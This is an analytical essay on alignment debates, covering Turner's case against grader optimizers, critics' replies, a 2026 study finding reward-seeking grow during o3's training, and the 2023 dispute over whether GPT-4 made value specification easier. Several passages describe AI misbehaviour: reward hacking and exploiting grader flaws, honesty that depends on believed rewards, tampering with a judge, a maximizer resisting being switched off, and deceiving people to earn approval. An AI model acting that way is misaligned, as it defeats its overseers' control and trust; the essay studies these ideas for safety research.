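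Turner thinks it is a mistake to ask what would happen if someone maximized a person's love of candy. The habits behind that love needn't assign a number to anything, so there may be nothing to maximize. A neuroscientist could instead search for the experience that makes the relevant neurons fire fastest, but she would probably find some bizarre stimulus that has little to do with sweets. The person cares about candy even though nothing in his brain would be safe to optimize without limit. On this view, the fact that people care about things is no evidence that a formula for human values exists.

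### Why an agent would avoid fooling itself

People decide what to think about as well as what to do, and their values influence both. Turner illustrates this with value-child's first day at school. His friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he keeps listening he will daydream through his maths lesson. Because he wants to learn, he asks a friend about the third homework problem and walks off. He doesn't do this to give himself a high rating for effort later.

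An agent that wants diamonds can treat a search through all plans in the same way. Suppose its current plan will yield 1,000 diamonds. It estimates that an exhaustive search has a 10% chance of finding a plan that yields 2,000 and a 90% chance of finding one that only looks good and yields none. The search would yield 200 diamonds on average, fewer than the current plan, so the agent doesn't run it. The researcher Vivek Hebbar made a similar point by asking how the agent's own evaluator would rate the plan of searching widely for whatever that evaluator rates highest. The rating will be low if it takes the evaluator's flaws into account.

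This is an effective argument against exhaustive search, but the agent in the example compares expected numbers of diamonds, just as a utility maximizer would. So an agent could have an explicit objective and still refuse to use argmax on its estimates. Turner goes further and rejects Hebbar's framing, in which a person's habits are crude approximations to an ideal utility function that the person secretly serves.

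Turner accepts that value-child can make terrible mistakes. One commenter imagined that the boy reads about neurosurgery, decides that an operation would make him more hard-working, and dies after asking a friend to perform it. The boy overrated this plan without searching for plans that he would overrate. Influences can also mislead one another. For example, a desire for luxury might lead someone to consider a gold laptop and focus on how buying it would help the economy, because that makes the purchase appeal to their altruism. Turner expects this to stop once an agent is intelligent enough for its values to reach some kind of settlement.

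How much this protects an agent depends on how well the agent knows itself. Value-child could avoid the conversation because he knew how it would affect him. An agent that explores new technologies or new ways of thinking will know much less about which ideas would mislead it.

### What the argument establishes

Turner holds that imperfect values don't necessarily lead to disaster, which is a narrower claim than that values are robust. In his view, arguments about searching for a grader's errors don't refute this claim if the agent isn't optimizing a grader. He thinks an AI's values probably have to be pretty good, but not so good that they could withstand a deliberate attack. He also grants that a superintelligent agent would kill everyone if it mainly valued something like paperclips, didn't care about people, and optimized the whole future hard.

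He compares two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white, to show how differences in values can be harmless. If both became superintelligent, both would still make diamonds. He thinks an AI that wants high evaluations of its diamond-making would not make them, even though its goal might look like a closer match to either fanatic's.

The example works because anyone who simply wants diamonds would be happy with either colour. Yudkowsky's examples are different. His mind without boredom replays one experience forever because it values that experience, not because the replay fools an evaluator. Turner's argument therefore removes one route from slightly wrong values to a bad future, but it doesn't address the claim that losing a single dimension of value could make the future nearly worthless.

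### Strong selection without a search

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote the longest reply to Turner. He agreed that grader optimizers have the problem Turner describes, but thought it was one case of a more general problem. A useful AI's plans must be much better than random ones, so some process must have strongly selected them. If that process selects for something slightly different from what people want, the results could be bad however the AI works internally.

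Shah therefore isn't reassured that a realistic agent might consider only two or three plans. A chess grandmaster may look seriously at only three moves, but years of training have already eliminated the poor ones. Similarly, if training enables an AI to propose plans that an ordinary person would think of once in a billion attempts, those plans already reflect about 21 nats of optimization before the AI compares any of them. Shah accepts that an agent could stick to plans much like those people have already tried, and thinks this would improve safety for a while. But people will eventually want new kinds of plans, and the problem will return.

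Shah asks why the mother should expect to get value-child rather than almost-value-child, who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This boy enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades keep falling. Similarly, developers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an AI for producing them. Or they might reward it for wanting pretty, transparent rocks, which would lead it to make diamonds at first but later to fill the universe with clear quartz.

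Turner replied that arguments about selection are too abstract and prove too much, and that critics should describe how a given mind would go wrong. In his example, a child who likes mocha and whose parent prefers latte isn't searching for the drinks on which they disagree most. He conceded that if an AI values paperclips and people value love, its plans will be systematically bad for people, because it will use the resources they need.

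Turner is right that a difference in values doesn't by itself make an agent seek out the worst consequences of that difference. But the problem in the quartz example requires only a lasting preference for transparent rocks and enough power to act on it at scale, not a search for errors or a search through all plans. The candy example doesn't resolve this problem, because deleting a habit leaves the object of the value unchanged, whereas the AI in the quartz example has learned to value the wrong object.

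### When neither design is perfect

Charles Foster, another participant in the discussion, defended Turner by arguing that developers of a grader optimizer have to get two things right. They must get the agent to care about the grader's output, and they must build a grader it can't exploit. If they want an agent that values diamonds, they only have to get it to care about diamonds. The agent then has a reason to avoid mistakes and can use its own intelligence to do so.

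Shah objected that this comparison allows the grader to have flaws but assumes that developers have instilled exactly the right value. Either approach can fail if it is carried out imperfectly. To instil a love of diamonds, developers have to reward diamonds and not pictures of them, so they must be able to tell them apart whenever the AI produces either. Shah thought this takes the same ability as building a sound grader. Foster suggested that developers could examine the AI's reasons for a plan even when the plan itself was too complicated to judge. Shah agreed, but said this would count as accurately evaluating the plan, and would help with a grader optimizer too. Foster eventually accepted that the advantage of instilling values wasn't obvious, though he still thought it was the more promising approach.

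Shah made one potentially important concession, that developers might manage with an 80% solution to the evaluation problem if they only needed it to instil values, whereas a grader under constant attack might need one better than 99%. Suppose an evaluator wrongly approves one attempt in 1,000. If training consists of 10,000 ordinary attempts, it will wrongly approve only about ten, which may hardly affect what the AI learns to value. But a search through 10⁵⁰ plans for the highest rating would almost certainly find a mistake.

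The advantage shrinks if training favours the evaluator's mistakes. If pictures of diamonds earn the same reward as diamonds and are easier to make, reinforcement learning will make pictures more common, and the evaluator may then approve them thousands of times instead of ten. This can happen through training alone, without a finished agent searching for errors. Turner's case is therefore strongest when the AI acquires good values early, before it is capable enough to find the mistakes in its training.

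Shah also questioned whether an agent with good values could safely be left to grow more intelligent. Many people would probably harm themselves if they could edit their own brains. To do better, an agent would have to think carefully about changes to itself and reject those that might corrupt its values. But a good grader could also reject any plan that made the agent much smarter without improving the grader. Neither this objection nor the one about rewarding pictures depends on the agent comparing every possible plan.

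### When a grader resembles a set of values

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change. A grader could consist of a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and rate a plan by a weighted average of the patterns it resembles. Deleting a few of them would probably do no more harm than deleting one of the candy habits. The grader could also learn from experience and give low marks to plans that seem suspicious.

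Byrnes added that Turner's design hides the conflict without resolving it. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, and the AI values what it understands as diamonds. If the AI finds something that fits its own concept but not the programmer's, the programmer will think it is exploiting a loophole, while the AI will think it has found an excellent new way to make diamonds. The AI's reluctance to fool itself won't prevent this, because by its own concept these are diamonds.

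After talking to Byrnes, Turner clarified that by "grader optimizer" he meant an agent that mainly or only optimizes the grader's output, not every agent that contains a grader. This resolves much of the dispute over terms, but not the objection about mismatched concepts. That objection applies to a moderately capable agent as much as to a perfect maximizer, although the damage depends on what the agent can do.

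The distinction is hard to draw even in a simple program. To show how value-child might plan, Turner sketched an agent that starts with a plan to do nothing. The agent generates five possible changes at a time, adopts a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds, and continues until it can't find an improvement. Shah pointed out that part of this program keeps changing the plan to raise the output of its diamond evaluator, and asked why that wasn't grader optimization.

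Turner answered that a real grader optimizer would evaluate plans by their effect on the evaluator, and would also come up with different plans. Training that rewarded it for high evaluations would have taught it tricks for getting them, so it might readily think of studying the evaluator's code. An agent that had been rewarded for making diamonds would be more likely to think of better ways to make them. Shah replied that the design's safety then depends on the history of rewards, which Turner's comparison had mostly left out. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line.

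This matters because Turner wanted researchers to abandon several well-known proposals, including agents that aim for human approval or for a high rating from an idealized version of humanity. Shah doubted that the definition supported such a broad conclusion. He thought developers could use a strong grader to supervise training and still end up with an AI that cared directly about the task.

### Whether reflection restores a single objective

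MIRI researcher Nate Soares doubted that values that only loosely influence an AI's decisions would stay that way. Turner had proposed training an AI around diamonds, hoping it would come to value them. Soares expected the AI to acquire a jumble of goals that had only correlated with diamonds in training. As it became more capable, it would look for the best way to satisfy those goals, which would probably not produce diamonds.

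Suppose an AI has separate influences favouring diamonds, sparkle and praise from its trainers. While it works in a laboratory, making diamonds satisfies all three, and nobody can tell which one matters most. With more power and time to reflect, it might notice that its influences conflict and settle on fixed weights for them. It would then have something close to a utility function. If sparkle had a large weight and was easier to produce without diamonds, the AI might stop making diamonds even though none of its original influences had changed.

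Turner anticipated a version of this worry. He imagined Soares objecting that getting smarter amounts to considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. He answered that an agent that already cares about diamonds wouldn't choose a way of getting smarter that it expected to delude it, because that would lead to fewer diamonds. The agent would still face an alignment problem when it designed its successors, but he thought it would have advantages that human developers lack.

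This answers the fear that reflection would lead to exhaustive search, but it doesn't show that the settlement would favour diamonds. An agent can preserve its influences and still combine them in a way its developers wouldn't like. Another critic complained that advocates of shard theory were so keen to reject the rational maximizer that they neglected how rational agents might emerge from collections of shards. Turner agreed that this was a substantial gap, and said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material.

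A consistent objective wouldn't necessarily be fatal, because small errors in its weights might do little harm. So this reply to Turner holds only if the optimization is strong and the objective leaves out something important, but it doesn't require a search through every plan.

### What training has produced since 2022

Turner told Shah that developers shouldn't design grader optimizers and, thankfully, wouldn't get them. He expected this because, as he argued in *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, reward changes a network's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. An agent is a reward optimizer in this sense only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task, such as a reward for eating pizza when it hasn't eaten any, to completing the task without reward. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the post's claims to model-free policy gradient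 methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of having it plan with a learned model of the world.

Turner's later work with several collaborators offers some support for the idea of multiple influences. They studied a small network that controls a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, and in new mazes the mouse sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Turner regards this line of work as strong evidence that AI systems learn a blend of goals, with different goals active in different situations. But the developers wanted the mouse to seek only the cheese, so the network also illustrates Shah's worry about instilling the wrong values.

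*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tests more directly what large models pursue. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward a style of Python code called the list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. The grader gap is the difference between the copies in how often they use list comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, for instance, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the graders' preference. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences helps to rule out that a model simply writes whatever style its documents mention most.

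Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using a version without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small. The pattern extended to honesty in a task where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the work. At the late stage, its honesty depended much more on what it believed graders reward. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

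These results count against the expectation that training won't produce anything like evaluation-child. They don't show that it produces a full grader optimizer, because the researchers' definition of reward-seeking includes models that please the grader to serve another goal, such as avoiding modification. They also don't show a model searching through all plans for the highest score, since a model can follow a grader's preferences on a coding task without looking for the most extreme way to exploit the grader.

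The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* accepts that reinforcement learning for capabilities can teach models to pursue reward within a single training example, sometimes by extreme means. But it suggests that developers can avoid this by paying attention to the model's internal state, for example by making sure it has robust values before this training begins. This is close to Turner's hope that an agent which already cares about diamonds will keep caring about them as it becomes more capable. The outcome then depends on whether the earlier values last through training that rewards something else.

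## The 2023 dispute over what GPT-4 showed

Turner and Shah disagreed about how to build an AI that cares about diamonds, but both approaches require developers to be able to tell diamonds from pictures of diamonds. To build an AI that cares about human values, developers would need a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. For most of the field's history, no machine could do this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, usually could if someone described the outcomes in ordinary language.

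That October, Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now consider alignment easier than they once did. All three replied that he had misunderstood their older work. The exchange mixed a historical question, whether Barnett had read that work correctly, with an engineering question, whether a machine that can judge outcomes makes alignment easier. Answering the first does not settle the second.

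### What the older texts claim

In the story of the burning building, the Outcome Pump has no mind and its controls don't accept English, so the disaster isn't a case of misunderstanding or disobedience. Yudkowsky uses the story to show how much a wish has to contain. The son can forbid explosions because he foresees that one would kill his mother, but to be safe he would have to record his verdict on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky compares this to programming a chess computer with a separate move for every position. He concludes that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality". That claim is about specification, but he then adds one closer to motivation, that a safe genie must share the values that led someone to make the wish.

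In May 2024, after months of argument about the essay, Yudkowsky added a note at the top. He denied ever having argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict, and pointed out that the essay's main example isn't an AI. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters to AI because it determines how much developers have to get a superintelligence to want.

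Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) considers whether programmers could take a shortcut by telling a young AI to adopt the right values once it is intelligent enough to understand them. Bensinger replies that they would have to write this instruction in code, and that nothing inside the AI at that stage could work out what they meant. If they wrote it badly, the AI would still follow the faulty instruction long after it understood human values perfectly. Barnett notes that this genie cares a great deal about the function its programmers wrote, just not about what they meant by it. People usually quote the essay as a statement of the motivation problem, but in its central case the trouble starts when programmers specify the wrong function.

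Soares made both points in his 2016 paper on value learning. In the abstract, he warns that a machine could be intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. He also wrote that human preferences are complex and often contradictory, and that extracting them safely from a model of a person "would be no easy task". MIRI's technical agenda combines the two worries in a similar way, using the example of an AI that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people to experiment on. Its programmers wanted a cure without any of this, but MIRI thought it implausible that anyone could write out such an intention in full, even for a simple task. Even an AI that worked out the intention by itself might not act on it, just as people use contraception despite knowing that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

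In the same agenda, MIRI hoped that a system could learn what its operators want in much the way that a system can learn to recognize cats from example photographs, even though nobody can write a rule that picks them out. So by this time MIRI did not expect anybody to list human values by hand.

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on specification in their talks. In 2016 Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and told a fable in which programmers give an AI the wrong utility function and the AI optimizes it with terrible results. A year later Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room while filling a cauldron. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. He also said the serious question about smarter-than-human AI is how to make sure the objectives people specify are correct.

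Arbital's entry on the value identification problem defines it as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from outcomes without value. Another Arbital entry describes a much more demanding ideal, a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. Such a function would probably solve "the whole problem", since a superintelligence would be good at finding out the physical facts. According to the entry, this needn't require writing out the values themselves, because a shorter rule might specify how a machine could find them. As of 2017, however, critics had quickly found fatal flaws in every formal proposal.

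### Barnett's argument

Barnett's argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* has two premises and a conclusion:

1. MIRI's researchers held that it would be hard to obtain an explicit, usable function whose judgments of outcomes match those of ordinary people.
2. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask how good the outcome is.
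3. So one part of the alignment problem has turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers thought.

Suppose the son in the wheelchair had GPT-4 as well as the Outcome Pump. He could describe two futures, one in which a firefighter carries his mother out and one in which an explosion throws her out, and ask GPT-4 to score each from 0 to 100. He wouldn't have to specify in advance that her health, her state of mind or the dog mattered, because the scores would reflect them whenever a description included them. If he could make the pump use these scores instead of his mother's distance from the building, it would no longer favour the explosion.

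Barnett's main point was that GPT-4 makes its judgments available, so a programmer could use it as a function. He didn't think MIRI had expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values, and he warned against this reading at the top of the post. He also didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. His evidence was ordinary experience with the model, which gives sensible answers to moral questions and usually does what people mean, not just what they literally say. He expected the remaining failures to disappear soon and offered to bet on it.

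Barnett also didn't claim that human values are simple. One reader argued that GPT-4's success couldn't show that they are. Yudkowsky had traced human values to the human genome in another early essay, and the reader estimated that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times larger than the genome, which leaves plenty of room for something complicated. Barnett replied that the important thing was having an explicit representation of human values that was easy to obtain, however complicated those values are. He didn't dispute the fragility argument either, and wrote that an AI with every human value except that it found murder acceptable could still be catastrophic.

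Barnett's standard was the judgment of an average person. He defended it by pointing out that Yudkowsky's story is about the judgments the son would make, which are already in the son's brain. Yudkowsky had also written that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he means that people can't yet build a powerful AI that reliably refrains from killing everyone, not that they can't build a perfect one. An average person's judgment is enough to rule out killing everyone.

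Barnett guessed that MIRI had been so pessimistic because it expected AI to learn to understand language only just before it surpassed people at everything else, leaving no time to use that understanding to make AI safe. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them hadn't expected anything like GPT-4's command of language before AI could match people at science in general.

### Predictions and preferences

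Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always meant preferences. He compared GPT-4's knowledge of values to low-friction ball bearings for someone building a perpetual motion machine, which would help even though the lack of them was never the main obstacle.

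In his account, the complexity of value enters the argument at a later step. Developers don't know how to reliably give an AI a goal they have chosen. If the goal were a single yes-or-no fact, they might succeed by luck or with a rough method. But human values are complicated and detailed, so a rough method is much more likely to get some of them wrong.

Barnett replied that none of this contradicted him, since he had distinguished specification from understanding and had never said that GPT-4 solved the motivation problem. Another reader tried to summarize where he and Yudkowsky differed. In this summary, Yudkowsky thinks an AI is very unlikely to end up with human values by chance because they are such a small target, while Barnett thinks developers can now describe that target briefly, with a line of code that amounts to "ask GPT what is good". Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate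 account of his side.

An alignment researcher in the discussion put the point more precisely. He suggested that what matters is how complicated a goal is for a system that already has a good model of the world. Suppose a network has learned a million concepts, one of which is human welfare. Describing human welfare from nothing might take millions of bits, but picking one concept out of a million takes only about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If training could select a concept the network had already learned, the complexity of human values would matter much less.

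However, the same network will also have concepts close to human welfare, such as what people call good, what they approve of when asked, and what earns a high score from human raters. The addresses of these concepts are just as short. Acting on any of them would lead to the same actions in nearly all training situations, so training can't easily distinguish them. A short address therefore saves developers from having to write out human values, but it doesn't ensure that the network adopts the concept they intended. MIRI's side also made a claim about motivation, arguing that the world corrects a system's false beliefs but not its unwanted preferences.

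Yudkowsky also objected to Barnett's choice of target. He didn't think anyone sane would put a language model's picture of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would prefer an AI to have values such as willingness to accept correction or a preference for low impact, and he thought training data contain little about these because people don't have such values. A commenter replied that people write about them all the time, so a model can learn the concepts from text. This seems right, but it does little to answer Yudkowsky's main point, because a model can know what accepting correction means and still not do it.

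Yudkowsky did change his mind about some things, but mostly became more pessimistic. He took the success of deep learning as strong evidence against a good outcome, because nobody can see how such networks reach their answers. He took the central role of language models as weak evidence for a good outcome, because readable English sentences might become an essential part of how an AI thinks.

### Phoning a friend

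Bensinger disputed the inference that alignment is easier if what is good can be described briefly. A program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good would also be very short, he wrote, but nobody thinks that it would solve part of alignment, or that phoning a local moral philosopher would. Humans could always make human-level moral judgments, he argued, so GPT-4 is good news only if it offers something they don't.

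Several readers thought it did. They argued that a person on the telephone would lack the background to a decision, couldn't take in all the details, and would be far too slow for an AI that makes thousands of decisions, while a language model could be part of the same system and have access to all its information. One reader compared this to consulting somebody as intelligent as you who shares your train of thought. Another pointed out that a model could supervise an AI's training much faster, and for much longer, than people could.

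To estimate the size of this last advantage, suppose a person judged one outcome a minute for 8 hours a day, 250 days a year. That person would make 120,000 judgments in a year. If an AI's training required ten million judgments, 83 people would need a year to make them, while a language model might need only days. The model could then judge many more situations, including strange ones that nobody would pay a person to consider. Bensinger himself had mentioned this kind of benefit as one Barnett might have in mind.

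Collecting more judgments reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If people occasionally press the wrong button, their mistakes tend to cancel out over ten million judgments. But if a model consistently mistakes confident explanations for correct ones, an AI trained on ten million of its judgments will learn the same mistake. The telephone comparison is too harsh, because speed and volume are real advantages, but it does show that GPT-4's judgments aren't valuable merely because they are as good as a person's.

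When Bensinger asked what the additional benefit was, Barnett answered that his main point was that such a judge had been easier to get than MIRI suggested, not that it would help with alignment. That answer defends his historical claim but makes his practical claim much less interesting, because if the judge doesn't help, the part of the problem that became easier wasn't important.

### What the cauldron was for

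Many readers saw the flooded workshop example as MIRI's clearest mistake. Soares had called it fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, but GPT-4 would not flood the room if asked to fill a cauldron. Bensinger, who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on MIRI's main presentations of the example, said it was meant to show that even a small, simple task is hard to express as a ranking of possible worlds that a machine could maximize without serious side effects. He said it was not about an AI misunderstanding the word "fill".

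Suppose the broom's utility function assigns 1 to a full cauldron and 0 to anything else. After a few trips to the well, the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. Another bucket would raise this to 99.99%, which adds 0.0009 to its expected utility, and nothing in the function counts against a wet floor. A broom that maximizes expected utility therefore fetches another bucket. Mickey could subtract utility for water on the floor, but the broom might then guard the cauldron in case somebody tips it over, or prevent Mickey from switching it off, since a broom that is switched off can't refill a leaking cauldron. A broom that stopped once it was 99% sure the cauldron was full would do none of this afterward.

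So even a broom that understood Mickey perfectly and had excellent English would not stop, because it applies argmax to a utility function over outcomes. Bensinger explained that MIRI had hoped someone would find the problem irritatingly easy, go to a whiteboard, and come back with a mathematical description of an agent that fills the cauldron and stops. He added that Soares had limited the claims in his talk to systems that model their environment well and are intelligent enough to see that being switched off would lower their score.

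One critic agreed that nobody knew how to aim an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. But this critic thought that any theory implying that training can't produce systems that do small tasks safely must be wrong somewhere, because developers were producing such systems. Another critic considered GPT-4 roughly a general AI already. He thought MIRI really had claimed that nobody knew how to get a general AI to do everyday tasks safely, and that it was mistaken because it pictured every such AI as an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

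Both critics have a point about what the example can prove. The broom shows that a maximizer with a simple function is dangerous even when the task is trivial, but it doesn't show that all capable systems are, since a system trained to carry out requests may have no function over outcomes to maximize. GPT-4 is evidence that developers can get a good deal of useful work from systems unlike the broom, but not that the broom would have been safe. Bensinger later said that he would prefer a different example because this one had caused so much confusion, and that MIRI should have been more explicit about how hard it is to give an AI any chosen goal.

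### Answering dilemmas and finding something to maximize

Soares tried several times to restate Barnett's argument before he found a version he could answer. In that version, GPT-4 showed that human values are easier to extract from human data than Soares used to think. He replied that the hard part of specification was singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that the world would still be good after a superintelligence had optimized for them as hard as it could. He said the hard part had never been knowing that you should call for help when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre.

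He didn't think this required a better moral philosopher than humanity already has. He thought a person's answers to dilemmas contain only a little of what would let that person create a wonderful future if they had time and many copies of themselves to think with. They would notice things they had overlooked, argue, try things out and change their minds. A list of their present answers contains only the results of this process so far.

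Barnett found this evasive. He argued that if ordinary people can identify something robustly worth optimizing, then GPT-4 nearly can too, and that if they can't, it is unreasonable to demand it of a machine. Soares replied that people can't do it directly, and certainly not in a form anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimizer. He said careful people could do it indirectly, by describing a procedure for finding out what is worth wanting, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

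Barnett also asked for a prediction of something people could do that language models still wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on data up to 1990, or on data that excluded everything written by people concerned with AI alignment, and then asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the upcoming models to come up with an indirect procedure of this kind.

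The test would show whether a model can have a deep and original thought about the subject, but not how well it judges outcomes. Almost everyone alive in 1990 would have failed it, including many people with excellent moral judgment. Soares conceded that the test was only loosely connected to the ability they were discussing, and that even a model that passed might be a poor source of values. If a superintelligence optimized for whatever GPT's model of a person would approve of, small errors in how that model reflects could produce a very different future from the one a careful human would choose.

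Soares also conceded that he doesn't think learning values is all that hard if developers may assume that an indirect procedure works, which brings him closer to Barnett than the tone of the exchange suggests. He estimated that choosing something worth optimizing for was less than 20% of the alignment problem. He had often started with the fragility of values because it was the easiest thing to explain to a new audience.

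John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Barnett had missed an assumption so basic that MIRI's researchers had never managed to state it clearly. He asked readers to imagine a machine-learning system that uses an impossibly powerful computer to simulate the entire physical universe from an enormous number of starting points. If one of these simulations matched our world, the system could predict what people would type when asked whether an outcome was good, perhaps more accurately than GPT-4. But the simulation consists only of particles, with nothing labelled as a person, a promise or a good outcome. To make the system pursue good outcomes, a programmer would still have to indicate which arrangements of particles those words refer to.

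The programmer could use the predicted answers as the objective instead. The system would then look for arrangements of particles in which simulated people type "good", and deceiving or drugging them might be easier than making their lives better. Wentworth's example shows that even perfect predictions of moral judgments aren't a goal worth maximizing.

Unlike Wentworth's system, GPT-4 learned from human language, so its internal concepts are probably much closer to ours than a collection of particles would be. One reader thought this was what had changed. In the older picture, researchers would build an AI from abstract reasoning and would have to define human values before it had any concept of them. Now they could build it from parts that already contained those concepts. The reader admitted it was still hard to find the concepts inside a network and use them to control it.

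### Two meanings of "human values"

A commenter who worked through the whole discussion concluded that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most readers meant what we learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI's researchers meant something like the result of coherent extrapolated volition, the values people would reach after learning more and thinking much longer.

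The two meanings can lead to very different answers. A language model trained on the writings of 1700 would probably have reproduced the common opinions of the time on slavery and religious dissent. It might have been an excellent guide to values in Barnett's sense but a poor one in MIRI's. Developers can get values in Barnett's sense by asking GPT-4 or a passer-by. The commenter thought that getting them in MIRI's sense would take new moral ideas and arguments, which would be about as hard as inventing new science and well beyond GPT-4.

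MIRI's meaning predates 2023. The commenter quoted Yudkowsky writing in 2008 that the real problem was to communicate the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully settle because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases. We would have to argue about many of them before we knew what we thought.

Barnett replied that MIRI had also considered a less ambitious plan. Arbital recommends that developers first aim for an AI that performs one limited task, rather than one that runs the whole future. Its designers would then have to convey only what counts as doing the task safely. Curing cancer without killing the patients is much easier to describe than everything that makes a future good. Even so, by Arbital's account, the change of plan would reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and identifying a safe plan was a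 large part of what remained. GPT-4 can tell many safe plans from unsafe ones and can ask its users about ambiguous instructions, so it is clearly progress on that part, even if its values are only those of an average person.

This is one of Barnett's better replies, because it doesn't depend on reinterpreting anyone's idea of an ideal future. But it works best for plans that an ordinary person could evaluate. A plan to cure cancer might rely on biology that no judge at that level can follow, and the judge would then rate how safe the plan sounds.

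### What the texts had claimed

Barnett's first premise is largely correct. MIRI's writers did describe specification as difficult, and they gave it a prominent place in the paper on value learning, the technical agenda and both talks. When Barnett explained that he meant an explicit function and not mere understanding, Bensinger replied that MIRI had never considered such a tool an important part of the alignment problem. His reply is hard to reconcile with the remark on Arbital that the right function would probably solve the whole problem, or with Soares's view that designing a good process for learning values was critical work.

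MIRI's researchers are also right that they didn't expect a superintelligence to be ignorant of what people want. Bensinger made this point in a 2013 title, and Soares made it in the abstract of his paper. Some popular accounts were less careful. *Value is complex and fragile* claims that a mind unlike ours would lack common sense and "wouldn't know what not to do". It compares the problem to a cake recipe that has to exclude squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. A reader who started with that account could easily conclude that the problem was ignorance, though Barnett did not draw that conclusion.

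Yudkowsky's 2024 note is right about the essay's argument but less convincing about its example. The Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and the essay makes no prediction about what AIs will understand. But Yudkowsky was writing about genies of varying power and intelligence, and he gave the complexity of morality as the reason no simple wish is safe. It was natural for readers to apply this to AI, and he does so himself in the note when he explains why complexity matters. In a review of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, one reader called his denial implausible and complained that the new interpretation turned a rich parable into a narrow point about algorithms.

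MIRI did get the order of events wrong. In an old discussion, Yudkowsky had praised someone else's suggestion that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett cited this as modest support for his view. Bensinger objected that a forecast about when machines would understand language isn't a theory about which part of alignment is hard. He was right to separate the two, but the forecast had practical consequences. If only a superintelligence could extract human values from human data, nobody could safely use such a system to help align the first superintelligence. According to the same review, it seemed in 2007 that any machine able to do the extraction would already be able to kill us, but by 2023 a relatively harmless machine could do it approximately.

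One reason for the disagreement is that Barnett's definition of value identification contains two different standards. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* defines it as specifying a utility function that closely reflects human values, "i.e." one that "can be optimized safely". The two standards are equivalent only if the optimizer is weak or the match is nearly perfect. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, the agent's function was wrong about only one setting of the switches, and an agent maximizing it would still choose the crash. GPT-4 meets the first standard fairly well, but nobody has shown that it meets the second under strong optimization.

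The old texts support both standards too. Their examples, such as the exploding building and the flooded workshop, are failures any ordinary person would recognize, so they suggest that ordinary judgment would be enough. Barnett based his reading on these examples. But the machines in them search for extreme outcomes, or make them likely, so the texts also imply that the function must hold up under that pressure. MIRI's researchers based their reading on this feature of the machines.

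No one is likely to settle the historical question completely, because no single text states MIRI's view. Wentworth believed that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have accepted his summary in 2016 as readily as in 2023, but he granted that they had explained their view badly and mostly through imperfect analogies. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained more broadly that the AI safety community has no standard argument for its critics to answer. They focused on Yudkowsky, as the community's central figure, and on the book he had recently published with Soares.

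### How much a queryable judge helps

Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher in the discussion, asked Barnett to describe an actual design. They arrived at one that used a future version of GPT as the reward model for an AI agent that would learn many kinds of tasks by reinforcement learning. Barnett thought there was a better than even chance that this general strategy would work to his satisfaction for roughly human-level AI. But he assumed that developers would also solve several other problems, including how to make the agent adopt the right objective.

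Kokotajlo pointed out that this assumption could mean at least three things. The table shows what an agent with each objective would do if it found a way to tamper with the judge, or found a harmful text that the judge wrongly rates as excellent.

| What the agent pursues | A chance to tamper with the judge | A harmful text that the judge overrates |
|---|---|---|
| Results the judge approves | Takes it | Produces the text |
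| Results the judge would approve if it were working normally | Ignores it | Produces the text |
| Results that are actually good for people | Ignores it | Doesn't produce the text |

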